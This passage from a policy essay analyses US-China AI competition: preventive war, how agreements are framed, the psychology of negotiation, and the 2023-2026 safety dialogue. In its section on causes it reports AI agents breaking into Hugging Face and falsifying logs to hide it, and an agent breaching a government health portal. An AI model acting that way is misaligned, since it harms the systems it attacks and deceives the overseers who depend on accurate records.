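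If the leader's advantage became so large that nuclear weapons no longer protected its rival, the rival would have more reason to give in than to fight, and the leader would dominate it without much war.

Aligned AI might also prevent some wars that begin by mistake. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be less prone than people to emotion and misjudgement, and could help states monitor arms control and make binding commitments. In Mearsheimer's theory, states often have to guess about each other, so better information should prevent some wars that begin because both sides expect to win.

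This argument is persuasive about the periods before and after the leader gains a decisive advantage, but much less so about the time in between. A laggard has its strongest reason to fight when it can still do serious damage but expects to lose that ability soon. Better advice doesn't help if the adviser correctly reports that the danger is 60% and the attack has an even chance of working. Confidence in alignment also reduces the fear of losing control, which is one of the best reasons to stop.

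### What would have to be true

For war to become acceptable to a government that wants to survive, four things have to come together. Its leaders must believe that AI will bring a decisive advantage, they must see a deadline after which it will be too late to act, they must have an attack that would work, and they must expect to survive the retaliation. How likely each one is depends on who is considering the attack and when:

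| | A laggard years before superintelligence | A laggard during its rival's intelligence explosion | A leader that has just built superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in a decisive advantage** | Weak, because nobody has seen the technology | Strong, if it can tell what is happening | Strong |
| **Visible deadline** | None | Perhaps months | The rival's arrival, about half a year later at today's gap |
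| **An attack that would work** | Could delay the project | Might come too late, because copies of the system can spread | More likely, with the system's help |
| **Survivable retaliation** | Yes, if the attack is small or hard to trace | Doubtful, because a frightened leader may treat any sabotage as the start of a war | Only if AI can defeat the rival's nuclear forces |

The conditions that would favor an attack by the laggard arrive at different times. Sabotage would be safest and most useful early on, when few political leaders believe in the danger. Once they believe in it, an effective attack would probably have to be large, and the risk of nuclear retaliation would be at its highest. The leading state has fewer such problems, but it has to be right about nuclear weapons, and Fearon gives it good reason to hesitate.

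An open war fought only to stop an AI project therefore seems unlikely, as Burdette and Demelash also found. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine because it carries much less risk and a state could attempt it while being much less convinced of the threat. It could still lead to war if the victim took it for preparation for a larger attack, especially if the sabotaged data centres also served its armed forces.

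MAIM is supposed to turn threats into talks, but it has the same timing problem. Early threats are easy to make but also easy to dismiss. Later threats would be believable, but negotiators might have only weeks to agree on inspections that take months or years to prepare. A government that hopes to use the fear of war to get an agreement would have to set up most of the inspections before either side was very afraid.

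## Does it matter whether an agreement is presented as safety or as a concession?

Inspections take so long to prepare that governments would have to agree on them while most people still consider superintelligence remote. Leaders would need support for an agreement at that stage, and getting it could depend a lot on how they describe the agreement. They could present it as protection from a danger that both countries share (a safety framing). Their opponents would probably present it as something given up to a rival (a concession framing).

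### One agreement, two announcements

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement. For five years, neither country will train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power, which is the same for both. Each will give the other a list of its large data centres and let the other's inspectors visit them.

An American president could announce it like this:

> Nobody knows how to control AI systems beyond this limit. Neither country will build them, and American inspectors will be in China's data centres to make sure.

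A senator who opposes the agreement could describe it like this:

> Our companies were about to pass this limit, and China's were half a year behind. The president has stopped ours and invited Chinese inspectors into our data centres.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw attention to different gains and losses:

| | Presented as safety | Presented as a concession |
|---|---|---|
| **What Americans notice** | China won't build a system that could escape control or dominate them | The American lead shrinks, and Chinese inspectors see American data centres |
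| **What Chinese people notice** | The United States won't build a system that could escape control or dominate them | China gives up its chance to overtake, and American inspectors see Chinese data centres |

In the last column, an American critic complains that the agreement lets China catch up, while a Chinese critic complains that it keeps China behind. A leader who publicly answers one critic may confirm the other's suspicion.

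### Losses weigh more than gains

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome against a reference point, usually what they have now. They also found that people dislike a loss about twice as much as they like a gain of the same size.

Suppose an American values her country's lead at 10 and the extra safety from the agreement at 15, and losses feel twice as large to her as gains. If she just added up the two values, she would support the agreement, which leaves her 5 better off. But if she thinks of the lead as something her country already has and the safety as something new, losing the lead feels like −20 and gaining the safety feels like +15, so she opposes the agreement. If she instead thinks of safety as what she has today and the lead as a prize still to be won, racing would gain her the lead, which feels like +10, but lose the safety, which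 feels like −30. The agreement now looks much better to her, although she values the lead and the safety the same as before.

Talking about catastrophe may not be the best way to sell an agreement, because people who are thinking about losses are more willing to gamble. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option.

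A president who describes a pause as a sacrifice to avoid a possible disaster is asking voters to accept a certain loss, so many of them may prefer to gamble on the race. He would probably do better to say that the agreement keeps both countries as safe as they are today. But people buy insurance, which is also a certain loss, so talk of disaster doesn't always backfire. These results come from hypothetical choices, and a minister who has spent months on a treaty may be less swayed by the wording than someone who reads a paragraph about it.

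### The same offer from a rival

People also think less of a proposal when they learn that an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In a 1986 survey, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked Americans in the street about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

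*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency in an ongoing conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan lower when they were told it came from the Palestinians than when they were told it came from the Israeli government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

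Reactive devaluation can be rational. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan he thought was bad for the Soviet Union, so in a conflict where one side's gain is the other's loss, his support would be a good reason for Americans to be wary. It would be a much weaker reason if both sides mainly wanted to avoid the same disaster. Reactive devaluation is most harmful to agreements about shared dangers, because people apply a rule that works for dividing territory to a problem where it doesn't work.

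In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people understand the terms of a proposal differently depending on who they think wrote it. An AI agreement would contain many terms open to such differences, such as the definition of a "large data centre". A Chinese official reading an American definition might look for the reason it covers so many Chinese sites, while an American reading a Chinese definition might suspect that a secret military facility falls just below the threshold.

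One remedy is to have a third party write the proposal. In the 1986 survey, support for the plan was only 10 points lower when it came from neutral analysts instead of Reagan. Another is for each side to adopt the other's ideas until it is unclear whose they were. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported approvingly on a commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, which argued that the two countries could "compete vigorously in AI" while reducing shared risks. The newspaper added that this requires no compromise on national interests. A Chinese official who repeats the argument can now cite his own country's press, and an American can point out that it came from Washington.

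### Why hawks can sell what doves cannot

People can distrust a proposal from their own government too. In the second study by Maoz and colleagues, hawkish Israeli Jews, but not dovish ones, thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for Israel and good for its adversaries.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test whether a leader's reputation affects which policies the public at home will accept. They found that hawks, leaders known for favouring force or confrontation, are better placed to begin reconciling with an enemy than doves, who are known for favouring cooperation.

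In one of these experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked 1,200 Americans in spring 2017 to imagine a president called Richards in 2027, when relations with China are very tense and the two countries are competing in the Arctic. They told some people that Richards was a hawk and others that he was a dove, and they also varied his party. Half of the participants then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had kept things as they were.

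The withdrawal was unpopular whoever ordered it, but it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points when Richards was a dove and by only 12 when he was a hawk. The researchers then told people how China had reacted. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, both kinds of president lost support, and the dove lost more. When China responded in a friendly way, people rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

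Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. People were more confident that the withdrawal served the national interest when a hawk ordered it, and the withdrawal made them see the hawk as a moderate. But Richards withdrew unilaterally. An agreement in which China accepted the same limits and admitted inspectors would probably do less political damage to either kind of president.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium* explains why senators might reason as these voters did. It uses a mathematical model in which the president knows whether a treaty is safe and most senators don't. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will keep its word. A moderate hawk would sign only if the treaty were safe, so if he signs, the senator can be sure it is safe. If a dove who would sign anything signs, the senator's estimate stays at 50%. If a dove who would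 sign every safe treaty but only half of the unsafe ones signs, the estimate rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67%.

A dove can close this gap by buying the support of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, much as Obama tried to do by promising money for the nuclear weapons complex. The bought endorsement is still evidence that the treaty is safe, because the senator would have demanded a higher price to support an unsafe one. If the dovish Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, the researchers write, he too could have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

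The history of American arms control fits this. The Senate approved Nixon's ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia by 94 to 0. Jimmy Carter had to withdraw SALT II, his 1979 treaty on long-range missiles, and Obama's New START passed by 71 to 26, with only 32% of Republicans in favor. The treaties and the times differed in many other ways, so the votes alone don't show that the president's reputation made the difference. Carter, for example, was close to a deal with the Senate before a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

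The model also includes presidents who are too hawkish to sign any agreement, because they won't accept even the smallest cut the rival requires. An American president who values AI supremacy above everything else would be in this group, even though his signature would convince every senator.

Donald Trump's hostility to AI regulation could make his signature on a limit very persuasive, but only if people believe he would refuse a bad deal. Sun, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that Trump is trying to shape an image as a peace president, and that this creates room for agreement. Wanting that image could also weaken his credibility, because a president who seeks a deal for the sake of his reputation, like the dove in the model, might sign even when it isn't safe. When Trump prepared to meet North Korea's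 leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks expected his hawkish reputation to help him at home, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical.

### What sort of leader can make a deal in Beijing?

These studies are about leaders who answer to voters. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that doves have the advantage over hawks in autocracies. A hawk's reputation is useful because it reassures a public that knows less than its leader and can remove him. If the public can't remove him, he doesn't need to reassure it, and the outcome depends on whether he wants an agreement. Doves want agreements more than hawks do, so they should make peace more reliably in autocracies.

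Some autocrats answer to party colleagues or generals, but Goldfien thinks this doesn't restore the hawk's advantage. Such people usually know a lot about foreign affairs and often supply the leader's information, so they can judge an agreement themselves rather than infer its quality from his reputation.

Foreign governments should therefore want to negotiate with hawks in democracies, who can deliver support at home, and with doves in autocracies, who are keen for an agreement. Goldfien tests the theory on two cases. Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin were hawks who used their reputations to win support at home. Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were doves who could make bold offers because they had little to fear from voters.

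If Goldfien is right, the United States may have the more suitable kind of leader for an agreement and China the less suitable kind, since few people would call Xi Jinping a dove. But the two cases can't show that other pairings fail, because both involved a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, and both ended in peace. Nixon's opening to China is an exception to this pattern. Mao Zedong was no dove, but he feared the Soviet Union more than he disliked the United States. Fear of uncontrolled AI could have a similar effect on Xi if he came to believe the danger was real.

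The theory also suggests that Chinese leaders need to present an agreement as a safety measure more for the officials who will read it and ask what China loses than for the public. Those officials have often suspected that American talk of safety hides another motive.

### Why Beijing suspects a trap

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans wanted to talk about systems that might escape human control. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic question and soon turned to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

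This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but Chinese sources express similar doubts. An article on the Hong Kong website China-US Focus says that, from the Chinese perspective, formal cooperation on sensitive technology often seems not worth the risk when distrust is so deep. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert warning that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as security threats.

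The United States asked China to discuss limits on dangerous AI while also restricting China's supply of advanced chips. To Beijing, the two policies look alike because both leave China with less AI than it would otherwise have. When the Chinese delegation brought up export controls, it was in effect asking whether Washington wanted to make AI safer or to keep China behind.

Sullivan offers another explanation for what happened in Geneva. He thinks Chinese officials didn't believe in AGI as Americans do, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and hardly relevant to how China was using AI. If so, better wording wouldn't have helped, because someone who doesn't believe in a danger sees every limit meant to prevent it as a pure loss. The two explanations also reinforce each other, since an official who thinks the danger is imaginary has to find some other reason why the Americans keep mentioning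 it.

Americans have the same kind of suspicion about China. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it has no interest in AGI and doesn't understand the risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because its leaders chose to be. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing winning larger concessions by saying it is less developed than the United States. American officials now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an agreement on hacking under Obama disadvantaged American companies.

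Each side can therefore suspect the other of using an innocent-sounding argument to gain an advantage. Chinese officials suspect that Americans who say AI is dangerous want to protect the US lead. Some Americans wonder, when Chinese officials say they aren't racing, whether an AGI programme is hidden in the mountains, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put it.

### How Washington describes its own policy

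The Trump administration has combined talk of safety with talk of winning. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes an American official who, speaking about the planned dialogue, described the Chinese as "substantially behind us". He said the two "A.I. superpowers" would work out best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that the government didn't want to stifle innovation.

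This framing is a clever way to make an agreement acceptable at home. It attributes the danger to terrorists and criminals, so neither government has to accept limits for the other's sake. The claim about the American lead counters the criticism that talks are a sign of weakness. But Chinese officials can read the same remarks. If they are told they are far behind and then invited to agree on rules, they have more reason to think the rules are meant to keep them behind.

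Trump's rejection of "globalist" regulation at the APEC summit in November works in a similar way. In American politics, "globalist" is a hostile word for people who supposedly put international institutions ahead of their own country. Rejecting globalist rules assures Trump's supporters that no foreign body will govern American AI, while still letting him bargain with Xi as one national leader with another. He could agree to a hotline and perhaps to limits that the two governments check themselves, but it would be awkward for him to accept the same limits if an international inspectorate checked them.

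The American label "super intelligence" is ambiguous too, because officials also use it for existing systems. It makes AI sound like a prize, so any limit sounds like a sacrifice. It may also make AI sound more dangerous, which would help someone arguing for a limit. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

The double meaning is useful to politicians but bad for agreements. A president could announce "guardrails on super intelligence" after agreeing only to exchange notes on testing today's models, and some voters would think he had stopped the race. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit on "super intelligence" might find that the Americans applied it to civilian products Chinese companies already sell, as the Chinese expert feared.

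Xiao Qian, also writing from Tsinghua, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China exclusively as a rival may produce consensus in Washington but leaves less room to cooperate on shared risks. The language that builds this consensus therefore makes it harder to negotiate with China.

### America First and safety

A president can use nationalist language and still make an agreement on safety. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Trump's approach to foreign policy could even make one easier, because he prefers bargains based on interests to alliances based on values. If the United States stops insisting on a liberal international order, it removes one of its oldest disputes with Beijing, and the two countries can make narrow deals on dangers they share.

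They see some support for this in Trump's words. He has called AI a possible "rabbit that gets away", which suggests he understands the risk of losing control, and he said in his inaugural address that he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker. They also cite the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued that Republicans might pay closer attention to catastrophic risks because Democrats had mixed AI policy with many other social issues.

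The most important step in Brundage and Werner's argument is their claim that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because it has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. Export controls only delay this. They add that a tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold increase in performance, so the United States can't rely on outspending China forever to keep its lead.

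If Brundage and Werner are right, the baseline for judging an agreement changes. An American who expects to lose the lead anyway gives up little by agreeing to limits, and gains safety. Someone who expects the lead to grow into a decisive advantage will still see those limits as an enormous concession. The main reason to expect such an advantage is an intelligence explosion, which Brundage and Werner don't discuss in detail. Their case for compatibility therefore persuades people who already doubt that the race can be won outright.

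They also explain why American wording matters in Beijing. If the Communist Party sees American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a single national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. They think China could then build an enormous data centre, using five or ten gigawatts, much faster than the United States could. They recommend that Washington say clearly that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. It could support this with actions that benefit everyone, such as paying to fix security flaws in widely used open-source software.

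Such a promise is easy to make and easy to break, so Chinese leaders may discount it. It must have become harder to believe when the administration published its plan for global dominance in AI, three months after Brundage and Werner wrote. The later agreement on an incident channel supports their claim that America First is compatible with some cooperation on safety, but it is too small to show whether America First is also compatible with limits on AI. Limits would also need the verification they call for, probably through tracking computing power.

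Trump's liking for deals also has a disadvantage, because treating safety as a bargaining chip encourages everyone to see it as a concession. In a deal, each side normally gives something up for what it gets. If Washington demands something in return for a safety measure, Beijing will reasonably conclude that the measure is a favour to the United States.

### Agreements in which nobody gives anything up

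Some writers want to avoid the problem by keeping bargaining out of the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments regularly exchange information and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without either side making concessions in return for action by the other. They would discuss export controls separately. Once they had rebuilt some trust, they might consider red lines or restrictions on releasing models.

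Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), similarly wants the two countries to share a vocabulary for AI risks, which they can do without adopting a common industrial policy. CICIR is one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks and has close ties to the Ministry of State Security. That may make Americans suspicious of his proposal, but it also makes Chinese officials more likely to take it seriously.

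A shared vocabulary would help prevent misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* may mean cyberattacks, political stability or a system that escapes control. If an American uses the hotline to report a "loss of control", the person who answers needs to know whether a model has copied itself to outside computers or a company has released a faulty product. The two governments can agree on such definitions without slowing their AI development.

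The China-US Focus article supports this modest approach. It describes strategic trust between the two countries as unrealistic and recommends limited cooperation based on a shared understanding of risk. Such cooperation could gradually answer the objection behind the Geneva failure, because officials who work through the same examples of dangerous behaviour may come to believe the danger is real.

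Presenting an agreement as safety rather than as a concession works for more modest agreements, but it can't get governments as far as verified limits on training. If a leader has slowed his own country's companies and admitted inspectors, his claim that the country has given up nothing will be easy to contradict.

### What framing cannot change

The imagined agreement set the same limit on training for both countries, but the same limit can affect them differently. On Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much computing power in GPU clusters as China in May 2025. If both trained equally capable systems up to the limit, the United States could run about five times as many copies, so the Chinese critic who says the agreement keeps China behind would have a point. If the agreement instead limited each country's total computing power to the amount China has, the United States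 would have to switch off about four-fifths of its own. American voters would see that as a concession however the president presented it.

Voters may not hear much of the argument. *The Ratification Premium* cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. A majority supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. The people who decide on a technical agreement are mostly senators, officials and specialists, who have time to find its unequal effects.

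Suspicion of safety language is also sometimes justified. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which was a real danger. President Kennedy also hoped that a test ban would hinder China, which hadn't yet tested a bomb. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud and exploded its first bomb the next year. The treaty was both a safety measure and an attempt by the leading nuclear powers to stay ahead.

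A country that is behind in AI can test whether a proposal is sincere by looking at what the leading country would have to stop doing. A ban on building systems that American companies already have would fail that test, since it would hold back only Chinese companies. A limit just above the best existing American model would do better, because it would stop American companies first.

Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation on great powers and existential threats, and Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, both find cases in the nuclear age in which appeals to humanity's common survival lost to concerns about national security. In 1946 Bernard Baruch opened his speech on international control by telling the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Few appeals to safety have been stronger, but neither the United States nor the Soviet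 Union would take the first risk.

The hydrogen bomb is an even closer parallel to superintelligence, because the decision to develop it came before anyone had built one. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop it. Most of its members thought the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. In January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead. By a well-known account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable one in 1955.

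Truman's advisers had no agreement that would also have stopped the Soviet Union, so they could present restraint only as something America would do alone. The 1963 test ban protected both sides from fallout and let them keep testing underground, which they did for decades. It required a much smaller military sacrifice, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19. A mutual pause on superintelligence would stop development itself, so its supporters would have to convince both governments that the danger is greater than fallout and show each that the other had stopped.

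## What brought Washington and Beijing to talk about AI?

The United States and China began official talks about the dangers of AI after a summit in November 2023. Three years later they had agreed on much less than the 1963 test ban contained, and the talks had failed once and then lapsed for more than a year. These interruptions help in judging the possible causes, because whatever drives the talks should have been present when the two governments made progress and absent when they didn't.

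### From Woodside to the lapse

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The meeting led to talks between officials in Geneva in May 2024, which failed when the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls.

Six months later, Biden and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a broader promise because it would also rule out AI that analyses radar signals and recommends a response, even if a president still gives the order. The agreement included no inspectors or penalties, and neither government had shown any wish for a machine that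 could fire nuclear missiles by itself. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they didn't seem particularly interested. He is not a neutral witness, but the dialogue did lapse, and Trump and Xi did not revive it when they met in South Korea in October 2025.

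### The revival in 2026

By May 2026 Sullivan thought the administration's attitude had changed completely within a few weeks. That spring, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing, alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior official said the White House hadn't yet decided how formal the channel should be and wanted to use the leaders' meeting "to open up a conversation".

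Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that month that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything.

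On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, during trade talks with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, after several on trade.

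Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a quick answer suggests the American proposal required little of Beijing, though officials had also had since May to prepare. Trump made clear that the channel didn't mean a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

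The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, expected them to choose easier subjects than AI and chips, such as farm trade, so they would have some results to show. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the technology disputes unchanged.

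### What the two governments have agreed

The clearest American text is the White House fact sheet of 26 September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The clearest Chinese text on Shenzhen is the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The White House had published no account of its own by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

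The American claims go further than the Chinese ones:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on AI risks** | Established (White House, September) | Confirmed in September, as an "AI" dialogue |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed (White House, September) | Confirmed in September |
| **Exchange of testing practice** | The US "expects" it (Bessent, 10 November) | Not in the Shenzhen account |
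| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Agreed (Bessent, 20 November) | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military |
| **"Minimum guardrails"** | Agreed, but not defined (Trump, 19 November) | Not in the Shenzhen account |
| **Limits on development** | None | None |
| **Verification** | None | None |

The source for the exchange of testing practices is a speech Bessent gave in New York nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This doesn't show that China had agreed to the exchange. Xinhua's report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive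 relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the new dialogue but not the exchange or the incident channel.

The military understanding also rests on Bessent's word. In the same interview, he said first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that autonomously picks out and attacks a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second. The difference matters to armed forces that are developing such weapons, and there is no text to settle which rule applies. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

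In the Chinese account, Xi proposed that the two countries improve their communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The account uses the word "agreed" only for drawing up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's version, but they don't forbid the Chinese military from acquiring autonomous weapons.

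The leaders could put promises in writing when they wanted to. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. Asked what "minimum" meant, he said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The September fact sheet had also included a promise to hold another exchange in the dialogue by November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's describes a meeting of specialists there.

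### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Earlier rules had mainly controlled which chips China could buy. The new ones also cover remote access, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply.

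The new rules could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Washington closed off both sources, China would lose almost two-fifths of its expected advanced computing power. The actual loss would depend on enforcement, since companies can hide behind subsidiaries and resellers.

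China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But Beijing didn't cancel the summit, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

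A dispute over chips ended the Geneva talks in 2024. In 2026 the two governments kept talking about AI while they fought over chips, apparently because they had agreed to handle the two issues separately. CNA notes that the Chinese account of Shenzhen doesn't mention chips. Separating the issues protects the AI talks from the chip dispute, but it also keeps computing power out of the talks, and a verified limit on training would have to control computing power.

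### Which causes fit the timing?

Alarm over Mythos is the explanation that best fits the revival of talks. It came a few weeks before the Beijing summit, it could explain why an administration that had ignored the subject for more than a year changed its mind, and officials cited it as a reason. The evidence that Beijing shared the alarm is weaker because it comes from Americans. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch up. That suggests a fear of falling behind or of American cyberattacks, rather than of an AI system escaping its makers' control. Any of these fears would give China a reason to talk to Washington, but only the fear of losing control of AI would give it a reason to limit its own developers.

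Chinese thinking does seem to have changed somewhat. In 2024 China's diplomats dismissed loss of control as an academic concern. In November 2026 Xi himself asked for AI to stay under human control, three days after *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion. These are only statements, but Chinese officials take their lead from them.

Break-ins by AI agents probably made an emergency line urgent, but they can't explain the revival of talks, because the best-known case came two months after the Beijing summit. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The idea of an emergency line goes back to Woodside, but in May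 an American official was still unsure what form the channel should take. In September, Bessent arrived with a specific proposal for incident alerts.

The AI gap between the two countries hardly changed in these years. It was already small in 2025, when Washington had no interest in talking, so it can't explain why talks resumed in 2026. Officials have mostly used it to argue against restraint. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

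The trade truce made the AI talks of 2026 easier but did not cause them. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, became the main American negotiator on AI because he was already meeting He Lifeng about tariffs. Both governments also wanted to avoid a crisis that could end the truce, which they have extended to 10 January 2027. But the truce began in late 2025 and led to no AI talks in its first six months.

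Personal diplomacy is a weak explanation for a similar reason. Every result since 2023 came out of a meeting between the two presidents, while the officials who met by themselves in Geneva achieved nothing. But this may only mean that presidents like to announce what their staff have already settled. The 2025 meeting in South Korea showed that a summit isn't enough by itself. Frequent summits do create deadlines, though. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each time their officials needed something to announce that wouldn't upset anyone at home.

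Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump meant this as a compliment, but relying on the two leaders is also a risk. The first AI dialogue lapsed when a new American president took office, and the second could end the same way in 2029.

American voters' worry about AI doesn't seem to have caused the talks either, and domestic politics in November worked against them. The Republican defeat in the midterms and allegations of Chinese espionage around Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry calls groundless, both strengthened Washington's China hawks just before the new chip rules. Xi has a domestic reason to stay calm, since he expects to win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. That may explain his patience over the chips, but the reason isn't specific to AI.

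The timing suggests that Mythos led the Trump administration to decide it needed to talk, and that the trade talks and summits made this easy.

### What each theory would have predicted

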